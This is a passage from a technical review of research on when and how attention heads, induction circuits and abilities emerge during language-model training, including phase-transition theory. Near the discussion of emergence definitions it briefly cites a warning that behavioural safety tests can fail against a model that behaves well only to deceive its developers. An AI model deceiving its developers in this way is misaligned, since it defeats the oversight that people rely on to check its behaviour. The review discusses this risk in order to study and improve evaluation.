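Researchers can avoid some of these problems by supplying the attention throughout training instead of at a single checkpoint. Baherwani and colleagues did so on an artificial task where they knew the correct pattern. The model sees a string of 16 random bits, x, and has to produce 16 more. Each new bit depends on three of the old ones:

yᵢ = (Aᵢ₁x₁ + Aᵢ₂x₂ + … + Aᵢ,₁₆x₁₆) mod 2

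A is a sparse linear map, a fixed table of zeros and ones with three ones in each row. If a row selects the second, seventh and eleventh bits, and these are 1, 0 and 1, their sum is 2, which is even, so the new bit is 0. Knowing only two of the three bits doesn't help predict the new bit, because the third is equally likely to flip the result or leave it unchanged.

When a one-layer transformer with eight heads learned this task, its loss had long plateaus and sudden drops. Each drop occurred when the model learned one row of A. In the drop the researchers examined most closely, two heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating on the positions for that row. Models trained with different random seeds learned the rows in different orders.

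When Baherwani and colleagues instead added a bonus to every head's attention scores at the correct positions, the plateaus disappeared and the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. On a harder version, where each new bit depends on eight old ones, an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while a model with the bonus finished learning in under 1,000.

This is clear evidence of causation, because the researchers changed only the attention scores and the abruptness went away. However, they designed a task in which nearly all of the difficulty is finding the right positions. Those positions are also the same for every input, whereas an induction head has to attend to different positions in different texts. Baherwani and colleagues warn that attention patterns that vary with the input may behave differently.

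Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, ran a similar test where the answer was not in the prompt. They trained a 44-million-parameter transformer on biographies of invented people, each with a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes. The model soon learned how common each birthplace was. Its loss then stopped improving for a long time before it began to learn who was born where.

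To find out what was happening during this plateau, the researchers saved checkpoints of one model and trained new models from scratch, each with attention patterns copied from one checkpoint. The new models had to learn everything else. They had no plateau when the patterns came from after the original model's plateau. When the patterns came from during it, later checkpoints led to faster learning. Patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 steps were worse than those of an untrained model, apparently because they drew attention away from the person's name.

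Zucchet and colleagues explain the plateau by how training corrects errors. When the model predicts the wrong birthplace, it can learn about the person only if the correction reaches the name in the text, and the correction travels back through the same attention that carried information forward. While attention is spread over irrelevant words, so is the correction. In this explanation, attention affects when learning starts, and the model then stores the facts gradually. This evidence also comes from a small model and an artificial task.

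### Larger models and multi-step reasoning

In larger models, the gap between a change in attention and a change in ability can be very long. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used prompts that define invented word endings, such as one for "big" and one for "many". The prompts show three of the four possible combinations and ask for the fourth on a new word. A model can apply the definitions or wrongly copy an ending from the most similar example.

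They blocked attention to different parts of the prompt at many checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Early in training, the model's preference between the two answers depended mainly on the similar example. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, this preference came to depend more on the word that states what is wanted. But accuracy did not rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model could not reliably write the answer without a list of options until about 3.6 trillion.

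The change in attention may still be a precondition. In every series of checkpoints where accuracy rose above chance, control had moved to the relevant word at least once by then, although in some it moved back for a time. But the change can't have been enough to trigger the ability in OLMo 2, which took almost another trillion tokens to get above chance. The order isn't fixed either, because when Yang and colleagues trained a model directly on the task, both changes happened together or accuracy improved first.

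They also tried to remove the obstacle. In a 360-million-parameter model, they penalised ten heads that tended to copy until those heads paid almost no attention to the misleading ending, but the model still never wrote the correct form. It learned to do so only from documents in which endings were defined and then used.

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) comes closest to testing how individual heads affect multi-step reasoning. The researchers compared models before and after further training on written-out reasoning, and identified heads that had become active in the circuits for hard mathematics problems. They then disabled five to ten of these heads in two finished models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, scores fell on all four tests. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they fell on only one, and the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 40% to 53.3%.

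These results don't establish that the heads are part of newly acquired reasoning circuits, as Park and colleagues describe them. The smaller model's fall from 30% to 26.6% on the AIME is a difference of one problem out of 30. Disabling heads that the same model uses for trivia questions reduced its scores on all four tests to zero, so it needed those heads more than the supposed reasoning heads. The experiment also disabled heads only after training. Nobody has yet suppressed such heads while a large model learned to reason, or copied their attention into an earlier checkpoint that couldn't yet reason.

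## Can components be studied with the same methods as abilities?

Several tests from the debate about abilities also make sense for attention heads. Researchers can check whether small models lack a head, whether it still appears suddenly under a different metric, whether repeated training runs give the same result, and whether anyone can forecast its appearance. They also need a way to recognise the same head in two models, a problem that abilities don't raise. The table gives rough answers for induction heads, the best-studied case.

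| Test | Task scores | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Do small models lack it and large ones have it? | Yes, in the reported cases | Only if "small" means one layer |
| Does the jump survive a continuous metric? | Sometimes | Yes, but researchers choose the metric |
| Do runs with different seeds agree? | Not always | On timing, but not on position or number |
| Can anyone forecast it? | For some tasks | Yes, for similar training setups |
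| Is it the same thing in two models? | Yes, if the questions are the same | Only by function |

### Definition, metric and identity

Induction heads form abruptly during training, but they barely meet Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence, which is based on model size. Olsson and colleagues found them in every model they trained with at least two layers, so the only threshold in size is between one layer and two.

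Some mechanisms fit Wei and colleagues' definition better. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. The paper presents this as a very strong counterargument to the claim that emergent abilities are a mirage. No change of metric would remove this size threshold, but the result doesn't show that any of the jumps on Wei and colleagues' list came from a lack of layers.

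The argument about metrics applies less to head scores because they are continuous. Aoyama and colleagues measured induction in single heads and in the whole model. For single heads, they measured the prefix-matching score and how much a head's output directly favours the right next token. For the whole model, they measured how often its top prediction is right and how highly it ranks the right token on average.

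All four measures changed abruptly at about the same time, but accuracy rose slightly later than the others. Accuracy doesn't change when a model moves the right token from 50,257th place to second. With the largest batch size, accuracy gave the false impression that the model had failed to learn the task, although the right token's average rank improved suddenly.

A continuous score still depends on the researcher's choices. Prefix matching detects heads that do what researchers already expect an induction head to do, and researchers usually summarize a model by the score of its best head. Short inputs can also produce high scores by chance. Aoyama and colleagues calculated that, with four-token inputs, a score would have to reach 0.72 to count as better than random attention. In some of their artificial languages, no head scored well on prefix matching, but the other three measures were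 good. These models may have used a different mechanism that prefix matching does not detect.

Components are harder to compare across models than abilities, which researchers can measure by giving each model the same test. They can't find the same attention head in two models by its position, because the heads in a layer start out interchangeable. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compared, across Pythia models and seeds, the heads that attend to the previous token. These heads tended to appear at around training step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, but their positions varied. In the 14-million-parameter models, they usually formed in either layer 3 or layer 4.

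The number of induction heads can differ between training runs of the same model. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer with four different seeds. Two runs produced two induction heads each, and the other two produced one each. Since the heads can't be paired off across runs, researchers match them by function. "Induction heads emerged" therefore means that at least one head in the model passed a test for that function.

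### A formula for the timing of induction heads

Forecasting has worked unusually well for induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, varying the batch size B (passages per training step) and the context size C (tokens per passage). They then fitted three straight lines to each curve of the best prefix-matching score, for the flat start, the climb and the plateau. They defined the emergence point as the place where the first two lines meet.

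They added six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which made 35 models in all. The number of training steps, or updates, before induction heads emerged was approximately

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

The numerator is about 574,000. With a batch size of 16 and a context size of 1,024, the denominator is 2.79 × 73.5, or about 205, so the heads should emerge after about 2,800 updates. Each update covers 16 × 1,024 tokens, for a total of 46 million. With a batch size of 512, the formula gives only about 780 updates but 410 million tokens. With a larger batch, the heads therefore emerge after fewer updates but more tokens.

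A model does not always perform better when its heads emerge earlier. With a context size of 1,024, increasing the batch size up to 64 made the heads emerge earlier and lowered the final loss, but increasing it beyond 64 raised the loss again.

The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the formula's accuracy because both counts include the product B × C, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. In a stricter check, Aoyama and colleagues repeatedly fitted the formula to 28 models and used it to predict the number of updates for the other seven. The formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

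Seeds made little difference to the timing. Aoyama and colleagues ran six combinations of batch and context size with three seeds each, and the standard deviation between seeds was only about 2% to 16% of the number of updates. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found tasks on which some runs succeeded and others failed. With only three seeds per setting, though, Aoyama and colleagues could easily have missed a rare failure.

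The formula is less reliable for large batches. It predicts that raising the batch size from 128 to 512 should cut the number of updates by 40%, but in the repeated runs the average fell by only about 16%, from 970 to 810. The formula may also fail for OLMo, which was trained with about 4 million tokens per update. It predicts that OLMo's induction heads start to form at a little over a billion tokens, and Aoyama and colleagues thought they had probably formed before the first available checkpoint, at 4 billion. But Xu dates the circuit in OLMo much later, at about 23 billion tokens. Xu's date and the formula's aren't strictly comparable, because Xu used a stricter test for induction heads and the formula dates the start of the climb. Still, the difference in dating rules would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

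Context size may not always have the same effect. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a study by Zucchet and others in which longer contexts delayed learning on an artificial recall task. A longer context gives the model more tokens per update and more repeated pairs to learn from, but it also makes the right token harder to find. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that the two benefits level off and the added difficulty then outweighs them. If so, their formula applies only up to some context size.

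### Text that produces no induction heads

Whether induction heads form depends on the text. Aoyama and colleagues found none when contexts were 16 tokens or fewer. More than 95% of passages that short contain no repeated pair of tokens, so an induction head would have almost nothing to predict.

To find out how much repetition is enough, they generated text with two controlled properties. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that occurred earlier in the passage. *Reliability* is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In "red seven blue four red seven blue two", three of the eight tokens are repeats, so frequency is 0.375. The second "red" and "seven" are followed by the same word as the first time, but the second "blue" is not, so reliability is two thirds.

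Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on different combinations. At a reliability of 0.1, induction heads never formed, however frequent the repeats. A curve fitted to the results puts the boundary at

reliability = 0.156 / frequency^0.378

If 90% of tokens are repeats, a reliability of about 0.16 is enough. If only 1% are, it has to be about 0.89.

This boundary doesn't apply directly to natural text. In web text cut into passages of 1,024 tokens, the average frequency is 0.46 and the average reliability is 0.14. According to the curve, induction heads need a reliability of 0.21 to form at that frequency, but models trained on such passages still develop them. One possible reason is that the generated text applied the same rates to every token, while in real text, names and set phrases probably repeat much more reliably than the average.

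In fully artificial languages, repetition alone did not produce the heads, as measured by the prefix-matching score. Each token also had to influence the next one. When repeats were frequent and reliable, it didn't matter how common the various tokens were or whether they fell into categories. When repeats were barely frequent and reliable enough, heads formed only in a language with both categories and a few very common tokens among many rare ones, as in natural language. These experiments varied the kind of training text, whereas Catteau and colleagues varied the amount.

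### Does model size matter?

Aoyama and colleagues found that model size had no significant effect on any of their four measures, which conflicts with Baherwani and colleagues' finding that larger models learn earlier.

The first result does not rule out a substantial effect of model size. When Aoyama and colleagues included model size in the formula, the 95% confidence interval for its exponent was −0.130 to 0.125. The largest model has about 140 times as many parameters as the smallest, so induction heads could emerge in the largest after between about half and nearly twice as many updates as in the smallest. All the models above 350 million parameters come from Pythia and share one batch size and one context size. Pythia's early checkpoints are at steps 128, 256, 512 and 1,000, which are too far apart to reveal a modest difference in timing.

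The two groups timed different events, but this can explain only part of their disagreement, because Aoyama and colleagues also measured accuracy and found no effect of size. However, they averaged accuracy over many random tokens, while Baherwani and colleagues mostly used single prompts.

An untested explanation is that the number of heads involved may matter more. The best prefix-matching score rises as soon as any one head learns induction. A particular prompt may need several heads to attend to the right places, in which case the model can't answer it until the last of them has learned to. If heads occasionally take a very long time to learn, the first success will come at a similar time in every run, while the time of the last will vary a lot. Larger models might then have an advantage on the prompt but not on the head score.

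A direct test would use one series of models with the same data, batch size and context size, ten seeds per size, and a checkpoint every few dozen steps early in training. Researchers would record the prefix-matching score and the probability of the correct answer on hundreds of prompts in the same runs. If the heads emerged at the same step at every size but larger models answered correctly earlier in training, size would affect how models use the heads. If the heads also emerged earlier in larger models, Aoyama and colleagues' data were probably too coarse to show it.

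### Measuring a head's complexity

All of this assumes researchers know which kind of head to look for. Wang and colleagues use a measure that doesn't require guessing what a head does. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many parameter settings work equally well.

Their refined local learning coefficient measures how precisely training has pinned down one part of a model. Take all the settings of a head's parameters, close to the trained ones, that change the loss by less than t, and call their volume V(t). The coefficient is

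λ = −log₂[V(t/2) / V(t)], as t approaches zero

Suppose the head has one parameter, x, and the loss rises as x². The values of x that keep the loss within t of its minimum form an interval of length 2√t. Halving t shortens the interval by a factor of √2, so λ is ½. A second parameter with the same effect on the loss would raise λ to 1, while a parameter with no effect would leave it unchanged. A high λ therefore means that it takes a lot of information to specify the head precisely enough to keep the loss low.

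Nobody can compute this volume directly for a real head, so Wang and colleagues randomly vary the head's parameters near their trained values, keep the rest of the model fixed, and measure the average rise in loss.

They did this throughout the training of a transformer with two layers of eight heads and about 3 million parameters. The curves for different heads were similar at first and then separated. A clustering program sorted the curves into groups that matched the heads' functions. In the second layer, it separated the two induction heads from the other six, which had mostly memorised common short sequences of tokens. The memorising heads ended with higher values, as one would expect if a long list takes more information than a simple rule.

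The two induction heads had nearly the same value when the loss was measured on ordinary text, but one had a much higher value when it was measured on computer code. Removing that head did the most damage to the model's predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, which supports the idea that the head had partly specialised in code.

The method also led to a mechanism nobody had been looking for. Some first-layer heads began by memorising simple sequences, then lost part of that information as second-layer heads began to handle more complex patterns, such as nested brackets. Further tests suggested that the first-layer heads had started to pass information to the second-layer heads.

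The groups found in the first run mostly fitted three runs with other seeds, so the method is useful for matching heads across models. There were exceptions, including a previous-token head that ended up in the wrong group. The method also depends on the researchers' judgement, though at a later stage than a head score does. They chose the number of groups by eye, from only eight curves per layer, and still needed ordinary tests to find out what each group did.

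The theory behind the estimates also assumes that the model has settled at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues don't guarantee the estimated values, but they have some confidence in their order, so a head with a higher estimate is probably more complex.

### Jumps inside a smooth loss curve

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) start from the training examples instead of the attention heads. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* argues that sudden changes are common during training but that averaging the loss hides them. If a model learns a hundred skills suddenly but at different times, its average loss can fall smoothly.

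The obvious remedy is to follow the loss on each example and group examples that improve together. But one example may depend on several skills, and its loss mixes them. The researchers therefore also split each change in loss according to how the parameters moved. They choose directions in which the loss curves most strongly, then calculate how much each direction contributed between two checkpoints:

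contribution ≈ (slope of the example's loss along the direction) × (distance the parameters moved along it)

They add a correction for curvature. For each direction, they then group the examples whose contributions change at similar times. They date the start of a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, the same rule that Chen and colleagues used for the emergence of grammatical attention in BERT. A breakthrough counts as hidden if it comes after the overall loss has flattened out.

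Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the output digits by their ordinary loss separated the digit positions, which the model learned at different times, but it did not separate digits that needed a carried 1 from those that didn't. In the purest group, only 51% of the digits involved a carry. When they split the loss by direction, the purest group reached 97%, and 35.5% of the groups had a hidden breakthrough, compared with none for the ordinary loss.

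The 97% figure is the best result among many groups. The method makes separate groups for each direction, which gives it more chances to produce a very pure one by luck. The result is still better evidence than a smooth curve alone, because carrying is a real part of addition that the researchers could check independently.

They also trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. The researchers refined these descriptions by hand, so they are less certain than those for addition.

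A group's loss can jump along one direction while its total loss falls smoothly, because movement in other directions offsets the jump. Whether a breakthrough appears therefore depends partly on which directions the researchers chose, just as a jump in a task score can depend on the scoring rule. Kangaslahti and colleagues regard the best choice of directions as an open question. Their method also needs very frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, so they have applied it only to small models. It doesn't by itself identify which heads changed.

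### Is a jump even the right thing to look for?

Some researchers think the search for jumps misunderstands emergence. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, define emergence by how a system is organised. A property is emergent if it allows a new, simpler description that still predicts what the system will do. For example, engineers can predict the flow of water from its pressure and total mass without tracking individual molecules. This description is useful whether or not anything happened suddenly.

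Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and expect an emergent system to meet at least some of them: its parts form a new organisation as their number grows; it changes rapidly at a critical point; it works with compressed representations; it finds new building blocks for describing its input; and what it learns on one task helps with different ones. They object that most writing on language models ignores this tradition of thinking about emergence, including the survey by Berti and colleagues, which mostly covers papers that equate emergence with sudden improvement.

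They also distinguish two kinds of system. In physics, complex behaviour can come from simple parts following simple rules, which they call "knowledge-out". A language model is "knowledge-in", because training puts a huge amount of structure from human text into its parameters, so an impressive ability may simply reflect what was in the text. For such systems, they argue, outward behaviour can't establish emergence, and researchers have to find the simpler description inside the model. Sudden improvement isn't sufficient evidence, because a computer program that works only once its last piece is in place also improves suddenly, and that wouldn't usually be called emergence.

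This standard gives nearly the opposite results to the definition test. GPT-3's jump in addition scores fits Wei and colleagues' definition, but by itself it doesn't meet Krakauer and colleagues' standard, because it doesn't show how the model adds. Induction heads barely fit Wei and colleagues' definition but are a reasonable candidate under Krakauer and colleagues' standard, because "find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next" is a short description that predicts a head's behaviour even on random tokens. Krakauer and colleagues also name a candidate that matches what Chen and colleagues saw in BERT, in which the loss fell sharply as a model acquired a new syntactic structure.

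Krakauer and colleagues are cautious about stronger claims, such as those about OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board. They consider this a possible case of emergence through compression, though it involved no increase in scale. But they point to later work that described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and they find only weak evidence that the model used it to choose moves.

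Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, also looks for emergence inside the model but is much readier to find it. Havlík argues that abilities are emergent because many simple units cooperate, and nobody can derive their joint effect from the units one by one. The ability to recognise a cat, for example, belongs to the whole network and not to any neuron. In Havlík's view, debates about metrics, loss thresholds and in-context learning overlook this. Havlík also stresses how sensitive networks are to small differences. In one experiment the paper cites, changing a single initial parameter by about one part in ten billion could have the same effect as choosing them all again.

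Havlík's account is too broad to settle the questions about jumps. If every ability that is spread across a network counts as emergent, the term no longer separates abilities that appear suddenly from those that improve steadily. Some outcomes also remain predictable despite sensitivity to initial parameters. New initial parameters change where induction heads form, but Aoyama and colleagues could still use two settings known before training to forecast when the heads would form.

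One can also reply to both papers, much as Wei defended exact match, that users and regulators have to deal with what a model does, however it is organised. A regulator who worries that a model could help someone build a weapon needs to know whether it can, and proving that the ability isn't "really" emergent would not make the model safer.

However, behavioural tests can miss dangers. Barez and colleagues warn that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust against a model that behaves well only to deceive its developers, and they examine how evidence from inside the model could complement these tests. So far, the internal changes that researchers can date and forecast well, such as the formation of induction heads, are much simpler than the abilities that worry regulators.

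## Are these phase transitions in the physicist's sense?

Many papers on both kinds of emergence call the changes they describe phase transitions. In physics, a phase transition is more than a fast change, and skills can appear suddenly without one. The best-known theory of sudden skills in language models does not involve phase transitions.

### Small jumps under a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's knowledge and skills come in discrete pieces, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and models learn the quanta in order of how often the training text requires them. Suppose that the text requires the kth most common quantum with frequency

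p_k = c·k^(−(α+1))

where c makes the frequencies add up to 1. Suppose also that a missing quantum costs one unit of loss each time the text requires it. A model that has learned the first n quanta then pays only for the rest:

L(n) − L∞ = Σ_{k>n} p_k ≈ ∫ₙ^∞ c·k^(−(α+1)) dk = (c/α)·n^(−α)

The excess loss is a power law in n, the number of quanta learned. If each quantum takes up a fixed number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the loss follows an ordinary scaling law with exponent α.

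With α = 1, the excess loss is 0.058 after 10 quanta, 0.0060 after 100 and 0.00061 after 1,000. Learning the 101st quantum removes only about 1% of the remaining excess loss, yet the score on a test that depends only on that quantum could go from zero to perfect. The share removed is roughly α/n, so with the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured, it would be less than 0.1%. Here abrupt improvements add up to a smooth loss, whereas in the argument about metrics a smooth improvement produces an abrupt score.

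*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the same reasoning to data, for models that train on a limited corpus several times. Repeated passes do not add new rare skills, so the number of quanta a model can learn depends on both its size and the amount of unique text. If learning a quantum takes some fixed number of examples, a corpus of U tokens is enough for about U^(1/(α+1)) quanta, and the excess loss falls as U^(−α/(α+1)).

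Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted power law on toy datasets. They then used a language model's gradients, the parameter changes that would improve each prediction, to sort its behaviour into skills. They tentatively report that the frequencies of these skills roughly follow a power law that matches the measured scaling exponent. The breakthroughs that Kangaslahti and colleagues found hidden by smooth loss curves also fit the theory.

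Other evidence is less favourable to the quantization model. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that it predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, in which skills are learned one after another, gives the same exponent for both, which seems closer to published results. Both models also predict that loss would not improve with model size if skill frequencies fell exactly as 1/k, which clearly disagrees with observation.

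Frequency probably doesn't determine the order of learning by itself. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them, and broad training supplied the prerequisites for a narrow skill.

Michaud and colleagues assume that a model learns each quantum, or discrete skill, completely or not at all. They explain why the loss is smooth even if a model learns each skill abruptly, but not why it should learn any skill abruptly. Researchers who borrow the theory of phase transitions from physics hope to derive that abruptness.

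### Kinks, jumps and infinite size

At normal pressure, water is liquid at 99 °C and vapour at 101 °C. Temperature is the *control parameter*, the quantity an experimenter varies. Density is an *order parameter*, a quantity that distinguishes the two phases. Since density jumps at the boiling point, boiling is a *first-order* transition. When iron is heated, its magnetisation shrinks continuously, reaches zero at about 770 °C and stays there. This is a *second-order* transition, with a kink in the magnetisation curve but no jump.

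Both curves are non-analytic at the critical temperature, meaning no single power series describes either curve on both sides of that point. A curve can be extremely steep and still be analytic, so steepness alone does not show that a phase transition has occurred.

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, explain how a kink can come from smooth ingredients. Suppose that the probability of finding a system with order parameter m is proportional to exp(−Λ·S(m)). Here Λ grows with the size of the system, and S, which they call the action, is lower for more favourable states. A simple case is

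S(m) = (r/2)m² + (u/4)m⁴

where u is positive and the control parameter changes r. While r is positive, S is lowest at m = 0. Once r is negative, S is lowest at m = ±√(−r/u). With u = 1, the size of m is 0 at r = 0.01, 0.1 at r = −0.01 and 0.2 at r = −0.04. The formula for S changes smoothly with r, but its lowest point suddenly starts to move at r = 0. In an infinitely large system, m is always at the lowest point, so this is a second-order transition.

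A first-order transition needs two separate low points that compete. If one is lower by 0.01, the odds in its favour are about 2.7 to 1 when Λ is 100 and 22,000 to 1 when Λ is 1,000. As the control parameter changes which point is lower, a small system therefore shifts gradually from one state to the other, a larger one shifts more abruptly, and only an infinite one jumps. A glass of water has about 10²⁵ molecules, so its shift is too abrupt to distinguish from a jump. A neural network is far smaller, so any transition in it will be visibly gradual.

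To tell a rounded phase transition from a change that is merely fast, researchers have to compare systems of several sizes. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the usual form of this test, finite-size scaling. Near a critical value x_c, the score of a system of size s should be approximately

A(x) = F((x − x_c)·s^(1/ν))

with the same function F for every size. The width of the rise then shrinks as s^(−1/ν). If ν is 2, a system 100 times larger has a rise one tenth as wide. If the width instead settles at some fixed value, the change is a *crossover*, which stays smooth even in an infinite system.

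### How much data heads need to specialise

Catteau and colleagues looked for a phase transition in attention heads, with the amount of training data as the control parameter. They trained BERT-Small, which has four layers of eight heads, on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 passages of 128 tokens, with five seeds for each size. Like Chen and colleagues, they counted how often a head's strongest attention linked grammatically related words, but they used the single best head for all grammatical relations.

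The loss changed abruptly over the same narrow range of dataset sizes in which this score rose. On small datasets, the models overfit early and never showed the drop in loss that accompanies these heads. The heads emerged at all four learning rates the team tried, but the team notes that keeping only the best checkpoint from each run makes the critical amount of data depend on the learning rate.

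To find out whether a true phase transition could produce such a curve, they analysed a much simpler attention layer. Each input is a short list of tokens, and each token is a list of D random numbers. One token, in a random position, also carries a signal, and the layer has to return that token. In one version, the signal has two parts. The first always points in the same hidden direction, and the second lies along another direction but changes sign at random between inputs. Each head has D adjustable numbers and attends to tokens whose numbers resemble its own.

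Both heads can use the constant part of the signal in the same way, but to use the part that changes sign they have to specialise, with one head responding to the positive version and the other to the negative. The control parameter is N/D, the number of training examples per dimension, and the order parameter is the heads' alignment with the second direction. Catteau and colleagues worked out what happens as N and D both go to infinity with N/D fixed.

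Below a critical ratio, the alignment is exactly zero and the two heads do the same thing. Above it, the alignment grows continuously from zero, with opposite signs in the two heads. The test error has a kink at the critical ratio. This is a second-order transition, much like the one in the formula for S(m). Simulations with D = 2,000 agreed closely with the calculation.

When regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) is weak, another phase can come before specialisation. In this phase, the two heads differ only because they have fitted different chance features of the training examples. Both are equally aligned with the constant direction, and neither has learned the direction that changes sign. A researcher who looked only at the attention patterns would see two distinct heads and might wrongly conclude that the model had learned something useful.

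In another version of the task, the signal has several independent parts of different strengths. The heads learn the strongest part at the lowest ratio and the weaker ones at higher ratios, with a separate phase transition for each. This resembles the ordered learning of quanta, except that the order depends on strength, not frequency. The sudden onset also follows from the calculation rather than being assumed, although each feature's alignment then grows gradually.

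The calculation relies on an unproved assumption called replica symmetry. To average over all possible datasets, physicists imagine many copies, or replicas, of the same model fitted to the same data. Replica symmetry means roughly that any two copies resemble each other to the same degree, so the good solutions do not split into many unrelated groups. Mathematicians have proved that it holds for convex problems, where the loss has a single valley, and for some others, but not for this one. Agreement with simulations supports the assumption. Catteau and colleagues say it needs particular scrutiny when regularisation is weak, which is also when the phase with uselessly different heads occurs.

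The connection between this theory and BERT is only a resemblance. Catteau and colleagues have no formula that predicts how much text BERT's heads need before they specialise. They also tested only one size of model, so they cannot tell whether the critical amount of data grows with the model's dimension or whether the rise becomes narrower in larger models. BERT also showed no obvious sequence of thresholds, since heads for the four most common grammatical relations all emerged at about the same dataset size.

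Catteau and colleagues accept that finite experiments cannot establish a non-analytic change, but regard the BERT results as strong support for their interpretation. That seems too confident, because a crossover could look the same. They also note that runs with different seeds varied more near the rise, as one would expect near a second-order transition. But this could happen on any steep curve, since a small shift in the threshold between runs makes a large difference to the score. They suggest repeating the experiment with several model sizes and training to convergence, which would be a much better test.

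### From data to training time

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, had earlier followed the same kind of attention layer through training on a steady supply of new examples. The heads first moved together towards the constant part of the signal, then stayed alike for a long time before separating. In a simulation with D = 10,000, the first stage began at a time of about 1 and the separation at about 10, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With several features of different strengths, the heads learned the strongest first.

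The long wait comes from the random start. Each head begins with an alignment of about η/√D with a hidden direction, where η sets the scale of the initial parameters. The alignment then grows exponentially at a rate C, which depends on how strongly the loss curves downwards in that direction. The time it takes to reach a fixed size is therefore about

log(√D/η) / C

Catteau and colleagues show that the same number C determines the critical amount of data. At regularisation strength λ, heads that ignore the feature stop being a stable solution once N/D exceeds λ/C. When every training example is new, the number of examples grows with training time, so a sudden change during training can reflect a threshold in the amount of data. They derived this link for strong regularisation and very small initial parameters, and accept that other sudden changes may come from the training process alone.

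Sagitova and colleagues call the separation of the heads "truly a dynamical phase transition", but they state this formally only as a conjecture. It says that if time is divided by log(√D/η), then as D goes to infinity, the moment of separation becomes the same in every run and the change becomes sharp. A heuristic argument and simulations support the conjecture, and Catteau and colleagues later derived the moment of separation for a special case by approximating the early stage of training.

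Even if the conjecture is correct, the transition sharpens very slowly with size. The alignment takes about the same time to rise from small to large whatever D is, and the wait beforehand grows only with the logarithm of D. With η = 1, increasing D from 10,000 to 100 million only doubles the wait. In real models, whose dimensions are mostly in the thousands, the change would still be noticeably gradual and its timing would vary between runs.

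In this layer, a feature also need not have its own head. When the layer had three features and eight heads, each head learned one of the eight possible sign combinations. A score based on finding one specialised head per feature could miss this kind of specialisation.

### A jump with softmax, a gradual change without it

Lavie and colleagues studied the first half of an induction circuit, a head that attends to the previous token, which they call the copy head. They gave random token sequences to a single attention layer with one head and required it to output, at each position, the token from the position before. They used the number of training sequences as the control parameter and calculated which attention pattern was most probable given the data and a preference for small parameters.

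With softmax, the standard formula for attention weights, the head can attend almost equally to every token or mainly to the previous token. At about 300 training sequences in the main example, the second pattern becomes more probable and both the attention and the loss jump, which makes this a first-order transition.

With linear attention, which uses the raw scores as weights, the change happens in stages. The head at first ignores the input. With more data, it passes through a second-order transition and begins to attend equally to all tokens. With even more data, its attention moves gradually to the previous token. In the theory, this last change is a crossover, though it can look fairly sharp in an experiment.

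Networks trained in the usual way closely matched both calculations. Every run with softmax attention reached the predicted best solution, but some runs with linear attention did not, and Lavie and colleagues left those out of the reported results.

They argue that whether a transition can be predicted depends on its type. Before a second-order transition, the order parameter fluctuates more and more, which could serve as a warning. The first-order transition with softmax gives no such signal, and they call the onset of copying "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". This is too strong as a general claim about forecasting, because their own formula predicts the critical number of sequences, which grows roughly as L·ln²L for sequences of length L. Aoyama and colleagues could also forecast when induction heads would form in softmax transformers from the batch size and context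 size. Someone who knows how thresholds depend on the training setup can therefore make a forecast even though watching a single model may give no warning.

Softmax does not always produce a first-order transition either. The heads in Catteau and colleagues' theory also use softmax, but they specialise continuously. The two theories have different tasks and take different quantities to infinity. Nobody can yet tell from an architecture alone which type of transition to expect in a full language model, or whether to expect one. Lavie and colleagues do not know whether adding the second layer of the induction circuit would change their result.

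They also warn that a formula for timing is not enough to identify a phase transition. For example, the quadratic growth with input length that Muşat and colleagues found could also occur in a crossover.

### A small model trained on Shakespeare

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report a transition during the training of a 3.6-million-parameter model. They trained the model on Shakespeare to generate text one character at a time, and repeated the training with five random seeds. They counted a generated word as correct if it occurs in the training text.

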